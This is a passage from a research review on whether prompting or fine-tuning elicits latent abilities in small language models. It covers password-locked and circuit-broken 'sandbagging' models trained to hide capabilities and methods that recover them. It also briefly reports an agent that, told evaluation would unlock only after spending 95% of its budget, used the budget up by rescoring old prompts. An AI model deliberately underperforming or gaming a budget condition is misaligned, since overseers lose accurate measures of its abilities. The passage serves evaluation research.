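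The result is a strong reason not to infer a missing ability from a failed prompt, but it doesn't show that prompting beats training in general. The GRPO runs used between 45 and 150 training examples, and with 150 examples, 24,000 attempts is 160 per example. Agrawal and colleagues used LoRA for the main comparison and found a similar gap with full fine-tuning on one task. They didn't test supervised fine-tuning, which produced nearly all of the token savings in Terminus-4B.

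An optimized prompt can also supply some of the knowledge it appears to elicit. GEPA uses a model to revise the prompt, with instructions to include niche facts about the task in case the assistant can't get them later. The test questions are new, so the prompt can't list their answers, but it may contain knowledge that was in neither the starting prompt nor the weights. Part of the gain might not count as elicitation under Greenblatt and colleagues' rule about the French–English dictionary.

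### Later tests of prompt optimization

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tested GEPA on two newer models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash, both well above the small-model size range. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, GEPA raised accuracy from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen and from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek. It improved neither model on HotpotQA, where it returned Qwen's starting prompt unchanged.

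The two HotpotQA experiments tested different skills. Giummarra and colleagues gave the model ten paragraphs that included the two it needed, whereas Agrawal and colleagues' system had to search for the documents. A prompt that explains how to write a second query could not help in Giummarra and colleagues' experiment because the model did not search.

An optimizer can also mistake luck for progress. If it tries $k$ prompts that are no better than the original and keeps the best scorer on $n$ validation tasks, the winner will appear to gain about

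$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2 \ln k},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between the two prompts' scores. In the DeepSeek run on HotpotQA, $\sigma$ was 0.181, with 9 prompts and 100 tasks, so luck alone could produce a gain of about 3.8 points. The winning prompt had gained 1.3 on validation, and it scored 0.8 points below the original on new questions. The formula is rough, since it treats the prompts as independent.

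Results on small models are mixed. In *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing*, Šléher, Brach and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. Each model had to send a question to a legal, financial or medical system, or reject it as unsafe or off-topic. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on valid questions and accuracy on questions the model should reject, so a model can't score well by rejecting everything.

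| Model | Plain prompt | Structured template | Template with chosen examples | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94.6 | 93.6 | 95.7 | 95.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.8 | 78.0 | 90.9 | 82.9 |
| Granite 4 Tiny 7B | 54.3 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 81.6 |
| Gemma 4 E2B (5B) | 93.8 | 89.7 | 94.2 | 89.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.0 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 90.6 | 80.6 | 70.4 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.4 | 20.2 | 67.8 | 48.9 |

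GEPA did not give the best score for any of the seven. It ran on its lightest setting with 30 validation questions, few enough for luck to matter a lot. More importantly, the ranking of prompts changes a lot from model to model. Someone who tried only the plain prompt would have badly underrated Granite, and someone who tried only the template with examples would have underrated the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model.

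With the plain prompt, Granite rejected 99.8% of the questions it should have but handled only 37.3% of the valid ones correctly. Adding examples to the prompt raised its accuracy on valid questions to 94.9%, so the model could evidently tell the three subjects apart. But it then rejected only 67.2% of the questions it should have, so some of the apparent improvement came from accepting more questions of any kind.

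A prompt tuned on one model may not suit another. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), a GEPA prompt did best on DeepSeek-V3.2, the model it was tuned on, but did worse than a hand-written prompt on some others. Prompts transferred better in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, where those tuned on Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 mini itself. Settings may not transfer either. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) reports that GEPA's optional step of merging two prompts raised GPT-4.1 mini's score by 1.1 points but lowered Qwen3-8B's by 2.5 under the same settings.

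An automatic prompt search can fail even when better prompts exist. In *p1* (2026), the prompt optimizer GEPA barely improved a model on varied reasoning problems, while a different optimizer trained on just two well-chosen problems made clear gains. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) used GEPA to search for opening words for the responses of Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B. Another search found short cues that worked better, although it had no information about which answers were correct. The comparison included only one GEPA run per model.

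### How much an agent gets from its effort

An agent's result on an open-ended task depends on its efficiency (how much it gains per unit of some resource) and its propensity (how much of the resource it uses before stopping). An agent that gains 4 points per 100 tool calls and stops after 500 calls scores 20 points, the same as one that gains 2 points per 100 calls and stops after 1,000. The first agent needs encouragement to continue, while the second needs a more efficient way of working.

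Experiments with frontier models show that a prompt or scaffold can change how well a model performs. In one experiment, an agent had to write instructions for a poem generator so that the poems would score well with a hidden judge. It could learn the judge's preferences only by submitting poems for scoring. With a limit of 1,000 scored poems, GPT-5.5 reached 0.133 on a normalized scale. It reached 0.412 when given a short note saying that the task was learnable, that near-perfect scores were possible, and that a score of around 4 from the judge was far from the best.

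The note contained no information about the judge's taste, so it is hard to argue that it supplied the ability. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, adding the note and some general advice on searching raised scores without increasing the number of poems scored, although the agent used about 1.3 times as many tokens at a larger budget.

Propensity was harder to raise by instruction. When told that the final evaluation would unlock only after it had used 95% of the budget, the agent used up the budget by rescoring old prompts in large batches. When the scaffold answered every submission with a request to work harder, the agent said in 13 of 15 runs that it had run out of useful ideas, with more than half the budget left on average. Replacing the agent at each submission with a fresh copy that had a summary and the earlier results worked better. Together with the note and advice, this roughly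 doubled scores at every budget.

All of these agents were frontier models. Telling a 4-billion-parameter model that a task is learnable may not help if the model can't generate better approaches to try.

The distinction is still useful for diagnosing small models. Cai and colleagues' search model almost never searched a second time, even though it was prompted to, which looks like low propensity. A scaffold could force a second search whenever the first one fails. If accuracy rose, the model would have had the skill but stopped too soon. If accuracy didn't rise, the extra searches didn't help and the problem would be efficiency.

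### Where prompts close only part of the gap

*HarassGuard* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that prompting GPT-4o worked well for detecting whether a virtual reality clip showed harassment. Prompting barely worked for the next stage, which was to classify the clip as aggression, invasion of personal space, disruption or harmless behaviour. The model saw frames from recordings of volunteers acting out harassment and ordinary play. Fine-tuning used 200 samples.

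| Prompt | Harassment or not, untrained | Harassment or not, fine-tuned | Four classes, untrained | Four classes, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 66.8% | 83.5% | 52.3% | 65.7% |
| With definitions | 80.9% | 86.3% | 48.3% | 65.4% |
| With reasoning steps | 81.5% | 88.1% | 50.2% | 64.2% |
| With examples | 32.1% | 66.9% | 54.7% | 68.9% |

In the first stage, better prompts closed 14.7 of the 21.3 points between the basic prompt and the best fine-tuned result, but in the second they closed only 2.4 of 16.6. This is likely because a few sentences can explain what counts as harassment, while the visual differences between its types are hard to describe. Lee and colleagues note that avatars don't react to a punch as people do, so a model trained on real-world footage has to learn new cues.

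The first-stage scores are less impressive when compared with a trivial baseline. About 76% of the clips in the dataset show harassment, so answering "harassment" every time would score roughly 76% on a test set with the same mix. The basic prompt scored lower than that. The prompt with examples scored 32.1%, as one would expect from a model that calls nearly every clip harmless. Adding examples is therefore not a safe default, even for a large model.

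In *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind*, Gao, Ge and colleagues (2026) found a task where no wording they tried helped. The model must turn a business problem described in prose into code for an optimization solver. This requires choosing the right mathematical structure and copying every number to the right place, and a single misplaced number makes the answer wrong. They tried six prompts on 248 problems with GPT-5-Nano, a commercial model whose size OpenAI has not published.

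| Prompt | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Base prompt | 49.2% |
| With extra reasoning | 50.0% |
| With a second pass to refine the answer | 50.0% |
| With additional points to focus on | 47.6% |
| With explicit warnings | 45.7% |
| With one worked example | 44.4% |

The best variants solved two more problems out of 248. The six prompts were similar, so their failure is weak evidence about very different approaches, one of which did help. On three other types of problem, Gao and colleagues put the numbers in a data file that the model's code could read, and accuracy rose from 38.0% to 65.3%. Padding the prompt back to its original length made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the model no longer having to copy the numbers.

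However, the file was made from the benchmark's own correct data, so the model did not have to copy the data itself. When GPT-5-Nano had to extract the data into a file, on 100 problems of two of those types, its accuracy fell from 47% to 31%. The change of format showed that the weakness was in copying the data, but it did not give GPT-5-Nano a way to overcome it.

Qwen2.5-7B solved 13.3% of 248 problems without training and 51.2% after supervised fine-tuning. But when the untrained model received the correct numbers in structured form, it solved all of them. It could already choose the structure and write the code, but it often failed to extract the numbers accurately from prose. Fine-tuning improved extraction mainly on problems like those in the training data, of which the model solved 88.6%, compared with 8.6% of unfamiliar ones.

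Better prompts may also fail to make up for a smaller model. *HALLMARK* (2026) used GEPA to optimize Claude Haiku 4.5's prompt for spotting invented citations. This helped, but Claude Opus 4.7 with the default prompt still caught far more at a similar false-alarm rate. The experiment didn't include a fine-tuned Haiku, so it can't show whether training would have closed the gap.

### What prompting and training cost

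Both approaches need work in advance, but prompting usually adds work to every run as well. The figures below come from different models and tasks, so they give only the rough scale of each kind of work.

| Method | Cost in advance | Added cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Selected trajectories (GPT-4o on AppWorld) | Solving 141 practice tasks, with retries | About 100,000 tokens per trajectory |
| Snippets (GPT-4o on AppWorld) | The same collection of solved tasks | Very small |
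| GEPA (Qwen3-8B) | 1,839 to 7,051 attempts per benchmark | Longer instructions, which an agent rereads at every step |
| GRPO (Qwen3-8B) | 24,000 attempts per benchmark, plus updates to the weights | None |
| LoRA on expert runs (4B to 8B models) | Expert runs, plus training on one graphics processor | None |

Optimizing prompts can be cheap. With GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA cost Agrawal and colleagues $86 for all six benchmarks, or about $14 each.

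If a prompted and a fine-tuned agent succeed equally often, the cheaper one depends on the number of runs. Let $F$ be the cost of fine-tuning, $P$ the cost of preparing the prompt, and $c$ the amount that the prompt adds to each run. Fine-tuning becomes cheaper after

$$n = \frac{F - P}{c}$$

runs. Suppose fine-tuning costs $300 more in advance, and a small model reads a million tokens for 10 cents. Two trajectories that add 200,000 tokens cost 2 cents per run, so fine-tuning pays off after 15,000 runs. An optimized instruction of 1,000 tokens, which the agent reads 12 times, costs 0.12 cents, and fine-tuning pays off only after 250,000. A server that stores its processing of repeated text would push both figures higher. Choosing new trajectories at every step gives up most of that saving, because the server has to process the changed prompt again.

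Prompting is attractive for jobs that run rarely or whose tools and rules change often, since editing a prompt is quicker than collecting new demonstrations and retraining. It is also the only choice when a developer can't change the weights. It works best when the model lacks something that fits on a page, such as the definition of harassment or advice on the second search.

Fine-tuning is the better choice for a stable task that will be run many times, especially when the difference between good and bad work is easier to show than to describe. The case for it is stronger with small models because they often make poor use of long prompts, as Gemma did with its examples, and are cheaper to train. A developer who expects new types of task can train the model with retrieved examples in its prompts, as Ferraz and colleagues did, and then add examples of the new types without further training.

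## Experiments on models whose abilities are known in advance

An ablation can show that fine-tuning helped a small model, but not whether the model already had the ability. Even if fifty prompts fail and fine-tuning succeeds, another prompt might have worked, and nobody can yet tell from the weights whether the model had the ability before fine-tuning.

To check whether a method elicits an ability or teaches it, researchers build models whose abilities they already know. Some take a model known to have an ability, hide the ability, and check whether an elicitation method finds it. Others train a model on data that exclude a subject, so that any large improvement in that subject must come from teaching. Laboratories similarly check a medical test on samples from people they know to be ill and people they know to be healthy.

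### Locking an ability behind a password

The method began with the password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues. They trained a capable model to imitate good answers when the prompt contains a password and a much weaker model's answers when it doesn't. Their default password was an ordinary sentence stating that the problem is special and needs careful reading. The password doesn't help with the task, so the locked model has the ability even by their strict definition, which excludes prompts that supply the ability.

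The researchers then try to recover the ability without using the password. A natural score is the share of the hidden performance that comes back:

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{locked}}}{S_{\text{password}} - S_{\text{locked}}}.$$

If a locked model solves 10% of problems, the password raises this to 60%, and fine-tuning without the password raises it to 55%, then $R$ is 45/50, or 90%. $R$ can exceed 100% if fine-tuning also improves the model.

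In the main coding experiment, the locked model was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that imitated the poor programs of a 1-billion-parameter model. SFT on a few good programs and RL without any demonstrations each recovered most of its coding ability.

Tasks with long answers needed very few demonstrations. A single one, shown to the model hundreds of times, often recovered most of the hidden performance. A model can't learn to program from one program, so nearly all of the recovered skill must already have been in the weights. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a single letter carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

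On two of the four tasks, even training the locked model on the weak model's own answers slightly raised accuracy. Those answers contain no skill that the locked model wasn't already showing, so the training had apparently damaged the lock.

Poor demonstrations can still hold a model back. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, did better than Llama itself but often stayed far below their hidden level, however many answers they saw. On a task that involved explaining mistakes in code, the locked model had learned through RL to write better explanations than the references, so imitating the references recovered only part of that ability. A fine-tuned model's score is therefore also a lower bound on what the model can do.

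Training on 512 demonstrations from one area of mathematics unlocked the other areas about as well as training on all of them. In a model locked on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations in one helped unlock the other. This transfer usually occurred even when each area had its own password, although the results varied between subjects on MMLU.

Kovalenko and Redchych's office assistant, by contrast, learned to ask before taking irreversible actions but did so much less often with unfamiliar tools. Broad transfer from narrow training is some evidence that the model already had the ability, though a newly learned skill can generalise too.

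### What reinforcement learning needs to get started

RL is the obvious alternative when nobody has good demonstrations but a program can check answers. One method Greenblatt and colleagues tried is expert iteration. In each of 50 rounds, the model attempts 640 problems, and the researchers fine-tune it on 64 of its answers, preferring correct ones.

Whether this procedure works depends on the model's initial accuracy. A model that is right 10% of the time produces about 64 correct answers per round, enough to fill the training set. A model that is right 1% of the time produces about six, so the other 58 training examples teach it wrong answers.

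RL recovered most of the hidden ability on the two coding tasks. It did much worse on mathematics, where the weak 1-billion-parameter model rarely finds a correct solution for RL to reinforce. When the locked model produced random tokens instead of poor answers, RL had practically nothing to reinforce. RL can therefore fail to recover an ability that is fully present in the weights, which is consistent with the stalled RL run in the Terminus-4B experiments.

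Greenblatt and colleagues found that a few mediocre demonstrations before RL often led to high accuracy in fewer steps than RL alone. Terminus-4B also progressed much more in RL when SFT came first, though Garg and colleagues didn't test whether a handful of demonstrations would have been enough.

### When a prompt does better than fine-tuning

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij et al., 2025) compared several elicitation methods on models with hidden abilities. It used password-locked models and a variant whose abilities were harder to elicit because of circuit-breaking, further training that disrupts the model's internal representations when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability, but activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations as it runs, did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning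 worked.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested more methods on both designs in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* ("sandbagged" means deliberately held back). The table gives the percentage of correct answers from two Mistral models, a base model with only general pretraining and an instruct model that has also been trained to follow instructions.

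| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
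| Training a few selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

On the password-locked models, five examples in the prompt beat full fine-tuning by about 30 points. Fine-tuning left one of these models near chance (about 25% with four options) and the other below it. Someone who saw only the fine-tuning result could have wrongly concluded that the models lacked the knowledge.

The likely reason is that Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned on few demonstrations, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. Full fine-tuning also gave unstable results, with a standard deviation of 17 points across five repetitions on the password-locked base model. Niyigaba and colleagues' own method, the last in the table, was much steadier. It finds the attention heads whose activity becomes least connected to that of related heads when the model underperforms, and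 trains small corrections to those heads only.

The circuit-broken base model's score depended heavily on the prompt. It scored 60.8% when testers wrote the first words of its answer and 26.8% when they gave it five solved examples. Both techniques are standard, but a tester who tried only the examples would have found no sign of the model's ability.

These scores depend on how each model was locked, so they are not a general ranking of prompting and fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their multiple-choice model to answer badly even when the prompt contained a solved example, which blocked the method that worked best on the locked Mistral models. They also made no special effort to protect their models against cleverer prompts.

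Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, dispute the finding that steering fails. They compare the model's average internal state when it is locked and when it is unlocked, and take the direction $v$ from one to the other. A state $h$ has the coordinate $h^\top v$ along this direction. Ordinary steering pushes the coordinate by a fixed amount, whereas Le and colleagues replace it with the unlocked value $t^*$:

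$$h' = h - (h^\top v)\,v + t^* v.$$

In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the coordinate was −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. Moving it gradually from the locked value to the unlocked one had no effect at first. Accuracy then rose steeply about 61% of the way along, near +31, and levelled off. Setting the coordinate to zero, another common edit, covers only 29% of the distance and recovered about a third of the gap on average. An intervention in the right direction can therefore have little or no visible effect because it is too small.

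With the right value at five layers, the edit recovered 94–101% of the gap in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, while fine-tuning recovered 90–103%. On code, the edit recovered 92–105% in three models specialised for programming but only 39% in Qwen3-4B, a general model. The claim that code needs fine-tuning therefore now looks too strong for some models.

However, the comparison favours the edit because the researchers used the password to identify the unlocked state. On questions about hazardous knowledge, the edit recovered roughly 90% of the gap when it used unlocked states from unrelated science questions, but only about 28% when the password wasn't used at all. Someone who had never seen the model perform well would have to work without those unlocked states.

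Fine-tuning also failed on circuit-broken models in Le and colleagues' own experiments. No method they tried recovered more than 19% of the gap, although the password still brought accuracy to within 4 points of its original ceiling. A failed fine-tuning run, like a failed prompt, therefore doesn't prove that an ability is absent.

### A model that never saw the material

The experiments so far show how often a method misses an ability the model already has, but they can't show how often it creates a new one. For that, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026), in *LittleLearner*, trained models from scratch on 88 billion tokens of web text that they had filtered to match the American curriculum up to Grade 5 (about age eleven). The models have 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters. Each has a control model with the same design and training recipe, trained on unfiltered text.

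When asked about Schrödinger's cat, the 5-billion-parameter model answers that it is a cat with two faces, while the control describes the quantum mechanics thought experiment.

The filter has to be strict for the experiment to work, and it seems to be. Li and colleagues ran it on 6,000 separate passages written for older pupils, and it let through 2.5%. Most of those were web debris or simple stories, and only three contained clearly advanced concepts.

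They then tested the models on mathematics problems sorted by school grade. Prompting barely helped the 5-billion-parameter model, which had already had some fine-tuning on elementary material:

| Prompt | Correct, up to Grade 5 | Correct, above Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 34.0% | 6.0% |
| Three examples, solved in full sentences | 36.8% | 5.9% |
| Three examples, solved in bare equations | 17.0% | 1.6% |
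| Three examples, answers only | 9.2% | 0.2% |

The model did respond to the examples. When they contained only answers, it stopped showing its working, its average answer shrank from 352 characters to 41, and it lost most of its accuracy. Written explanations of the method changed neither its answers nor its score. The paper's appendix describes the hand-written example solutions as covering the 43 elementary topics, so some may not have closely matched the problems above Grade 5.

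RL clearly raised accuracy on elementary problems, but only modestly on problems from higher grades. It made no difference whether the RL problems came from the elementary curriculum or from all grades. RL on the same all-grade problems helped the control model much more above Grade 5. RL evidently amplified abilities learned in pretraining, and LittleLearner had learned little advanced mathematics there. Larger models did somewhat better on problems from Grades 6 and 7, which still rely on elementary arithmetic, but size made essentially no difference in Grade 8.

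Bad luck doesn't explain the low scores. Li and colleagues let the model try each problem up to 1,024 times, and it solved hardly any new problems after about the first hundred attempts. It did solve some Grade 8 problems, fewer than half as many as the control according to the main text and about two thirds as many according to the appendix. On either figure, grade level separates abilities imperfectly, because a problem from a later grade may need only elementary arithmetic. Li and colleagues had to remove one Grade 6 topic because its problems were indistinguishable from Grade 3 ones.

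Li and colleagues did not test whether SFT on a few thousand demonstrations of Grade 8 mathematics would teach it to LittleLearner, which is the comparison that matters most for Terminus-4B and the other fine-tuned agents. Their SFT used only elementary material. Their RL used only problems that the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, so it never practised on problems it failed every time. The results suggest that examples and RL mostly bring out abilities the model already has. They provide little evidence about SFT on new material, which can teach new abilities in simple cases. Petrov and colleagues' small network, for example, learned to count digits from a rank-1 adapter.

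LittleLearner is also a weak learner by current standards. Li and colleagues compared it with Gemma 2B, an ordinary small model trained on 2 trillion tokens. They acknowledge that learning from examples in the prompt may be less pronounced at LittleLearner's scale than in frontier models.

RL achieved more in other controlled experiments. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) also chose their models' pretraining data. They counted a gain as real only if RL raised the share of problems that a model could solve within 128 attempts. RL did this when pretraining had left room for improvement and the RL problems were just beyond what the model could already do. Problems that were too easy or too hard produced no such gain. Grade 8 mathematics may have been too far beyond LittleLearner's abilities, in which case a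 more gradual sequence of problems might help it progress further.

### How a locked ability differs from an unused one

A small model that does a job badly under ordinary instructions hasn't been trained to hide its ability, as a password-locked model has. Most of the differences between the two make the password-locked model's hidden ability easier to recover.

The researchers recently trained the locked model to give good answers with the password, so recovery only has to trigger behaviour the model has already fully learned. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that hidden abilities may be less prominent in realistic models, and that their results are less informative about unintentional failures than about deliberate ones.

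An experiment on tiny networks with 18 million parameters tested part of this concern. Networks trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as networks that acquired it later through fine-tuning. Both kinds were eventually unlocked, and the number of demonstrations stayed small. Shallow locks therefore explain only part of why recovery was easy.

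Internal mechanisms may differ as well. Le and colleagues also studied models that gave wrong answers because a prompt told them to. The direction that restored those models recovered practically nothing in models fine-tuned to give wrong answers, even though both kinds of model behaved alike. If two artificial failures have so little in common internally, we have little reason to expect a natural failure to resemble either. The edit has not been tested on models that nobody had trained or told to fail.

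A small model may also be in an intermediate state that neither experiment represents. In *Primitives and Paths* (2026), Qu describes a model's starting point by measuring whether complete solutions turn up in a feasible number of attempts and whether the model can carry out each part of a solution separately.

| Complete solutions turn up | Model can do the parts | What training has to do |
|---|---|---|
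| Yes | Yes | Make the solutions more frequent |
| No | Yes | Teach the model to combine the parts |
| No | No | Teach the missing parts |

A password-locked model with a passable weak mode belongs in the first row, and LittleLearner facing Grade 8 mathematics is mostly in the last. Cai and colleagues' search model may belong in the middle row, because it could search and read the results but almost never searched a second time. Qu tested three small models on artificial tasks that combine simple skills and found that mastering each skill doesn't guarantee that RL can teach the combination. A model in this position already has the component skills but not the combined ability.

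These experiments scored answers to single questions and did not measure the number of steps in a run, so an agent that solves its tasks in twice the necessary steps would count as having no hidden ability. In a test closer to the work of small agents, researchers could train a terminal agent to work efficiently when given a password and wastefully otherwise, then count how many demonstrations it needs to work efficiently without the password. If ten were enough, the fast recoveries on code and mathematics would probably extend to whole trajectories.

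The same count would be informative for existing agents. Cai and colleagues' search model, for example, may not have needed all of its 2,168 training records. If ten demonstrations were enough to make it search again when it should, including on topics and tools absent from those ten, a latent ability would be the better explanation. If it needed thousands, it would still be unclear whether the ability was latent, because some abilities known to be present take hundreds of demonstrations to recover.

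## Measuring whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it

An ordinary small model can score the same before and after fine-tuning whether the training reveals an ability or teaches it, with a low score before and a high one afterwards. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have looked at how much of the model has to change, how much information the training supplies, and what the model can do before fine-tuning when it gets many attempts.

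### How few parameters are enough

If the weights already support an ability, a very small change to them might bring it out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) tested this by training only a small number of randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained model and its fully fine-tuned version. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

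The share of the gap recovered follows a logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off. With the number of trained parameters $d$ on a logarithmic scale, such a curve has the form

$$R(d) = \frac{1}{1 + (d_{50}/d)^s},$$

where $d_{50}$ parameters recover half the gap and $s$ sets the steepness. For illustration, suppose that 100 parameters recover half the gap and 10,000 recover 95%, which makes $s$ about 0.64. Then 10 parameters recover 19% and 1,000 recover 81%. A low $d_{50}$ suggests elicitation, because so few numbers can't store much. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 200 bytes, about as much as two sentences of text. That is too little to explain how to do arithmetic but could be enough to make a model use arithmetic it already knows.

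In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their method multiplies each trained number by a fixed random matrix and adds the result along the main directions of the model's weight matrices, so changing one number shifts many weights at once.

| Trained parameters | Accuracy after RL | Accuracy after SFT |
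|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen parameters take up 26 bytes, the same as the sentence "Think it through in steps." Training so few parameters is unlikely to have taught the model mathematics.

Some of the 15-point gain may not come from better mathematical ability, because the low starting score of 76% may partly reflect the prompt or the answer format. In another comparison in the same paper, which uses a baseline from earlier work, the model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% after training 13 parameters on a harder set of problems.

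The difference between RL and SFT is a bigger problem for using parameter counts as a test. Morris and colleagues report that SFT needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than RL to reach the same performance. They suggest that a demonstration contains many details that don't matter, such as its exact wording, and SFT trains the model to copy them all. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, but that bit is about success. The same latent ability can therefore appear to need a small update with RL and a large one with SFT.

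The number of parameters needed also depends on the demonstrations and the size of the model. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) found that the minimum number needed to reach a given accuracy varies with the style of reasoning in the training data. In Morris and colleagues' results on six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 parameters gave the 7-billion-parameter model 66% of the gain from full training, while training 16 parameters gave a 3-billion-parameter model 29%.

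For a small agent distilled from a stronger model's runs, a high count would therefore mean little, because SFT might need many parameters just to copy the teacher's phrasing. A low count would be more informative, especially if it stayed low on new kinds of task. It still wouldn't prove that the model already had the ability, since Petrov and colleagues taught a small network to count digits with a rank-1 adapter.

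### How many bits the training supplies

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much information a model takes from its training examples. They explain the measure with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions. Only Alice has the answers, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible.

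Alice compresses each answer using the model's own predictions. An answer the model gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so an answer with probability 1/4 takes 2 bits and one with probability 0.93 takes about 0.1. After each answer, Alice and Bob train their copies of the model on it in exactly the same way. If the model is learning, later answers take fewer bits.

Excess description length (EDL) is the total that Alice sends, minus what the same number of new answers would cost under the final model:

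$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[-\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i \mid x_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right].$$

Here $\theta_{i-1}$ stands for the weights just before training on example $i$, $\theta^*$ for the final weights, and $L_{\text{test}}$ for the average number of bits needed to encode an unseen answer. Subtracting the second term leaves only information that helps with new questions. If the answers are random, for example, the model may memorise them, but new answers take as many bits to encode as before and the EDL is about zero.

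Suppose two models are fine-tuned on questions with four options each. Both start at chance, a loss of 2 bits per answer, and end at 0.1 bits. The first model already has the ability. Its loss is 2 bits on the first answer, 0.5 on the second and 0.1 on every later one, so its EDL is 1.9 + 0.4, or 2.3 bits. The second model has to learn the subject, and its loss falls steadily from 2 bits to 0.1 over 1,000 examples. Its EDL is about 950 bits, although both models start and finish with the same loss.

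The shape of the curve as the training set grows is also informative. Donoway and colleagues work out an idealised case of teaching in which a task consists of $K$ separate concepts. Each example shows one concept at random, and seeing a concept once is enough to learn it. An answer about an unknown concept costs $\Delta$ bits more than one about a known concept. After $n$ examples, a share of about $e^{-n/K}$ of the concepts is still unknown. Alice has paid $\Delta$ for each concept seen so far, and the final model would still pay $\Delta$ whenever a new question concerned an unknown one. This gives

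$$\text{EDL} \approx K\Delta\,(1 - e^{-n/K}) - n\Delta\,e^{-n/K}.$$

Say a terminal helper has to learn the error formats of 100 build tools, and each unfamiliar format costs 4 extra bits.

| Training examples | Extra bits Alice sends | Extra bits for as many new answers | EDL | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38.1 | 36.2 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 157.4 | 121.3 | 36.1 | 0.72 |
| 180 | 333.9 | 119.0 | 214.9 | 1.19 |
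| 500 | 397.3 | 13.5 | 383.8 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 400.0 | 0.2 | 399.8 | 0.40 |

With ten examples, the helper learns so few formats that training hardly helps on new questions. The EDL per example rises until about 1.8 examples per concept, then falls because further examples mostly repeat formats the helper has already learned.

Elicitation has no such rise. Suppose the model can already do eight tasks but has no information about which one the user wants, and each task would give a different answer to the first question. The first answer takes $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits to encode and identifies the task, so later answers add no bits. The EDL stays at 3 bits however many examples follow, so the EDL per example falls from 3 bits after one example to 0.3 after ten.

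Real models will often fall between these cases. If the terminal helper already knew 90 of the 100 formats, the curve would have the same shape, but the EDL would level off at 40 bits instead of 400. A rise in EDL per example suggests that the model lacked some of the information it needed, and the total indicates how much.

*Bits That Count*, the experimental companion to this theory, found the two patterns across several model families and kinds of task. In one experiment, the researchers taught a model a skill such as multiplication before measuring a related task. This turned the teaching pattern into the elicitation pattern and reduced the information thresholds by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This experiment is the best evidence for the measure because the researchers controlled whether the model had the skill.

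EDL would be hard to apply to Terminus-4B. The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it applies to the first stage of training but not the second. The demonstrations are long runs and reports, and most of their tokens reflect the teacher's wording or the required format. EDL would also count the bits needed to learn these. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens that contain the answer, but a report on a failed build has no single answer token.

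The search model in Cai and colleagues' experiments would be easier to measure, since a researcher could count only the bits for its decision to search again or stop. EDL also depends on the training settings. A low learning rate gives even a latent ability a high EDL, so both sides of any comparison must use the same settings.

### What many attempts can show

A simpler approach is to let the untrained model try again and again. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each independent attempt at a task has a 2% chance of success, then

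$$\text{pass@}100 = 1 - 0.98^{100} = 0.87.$$

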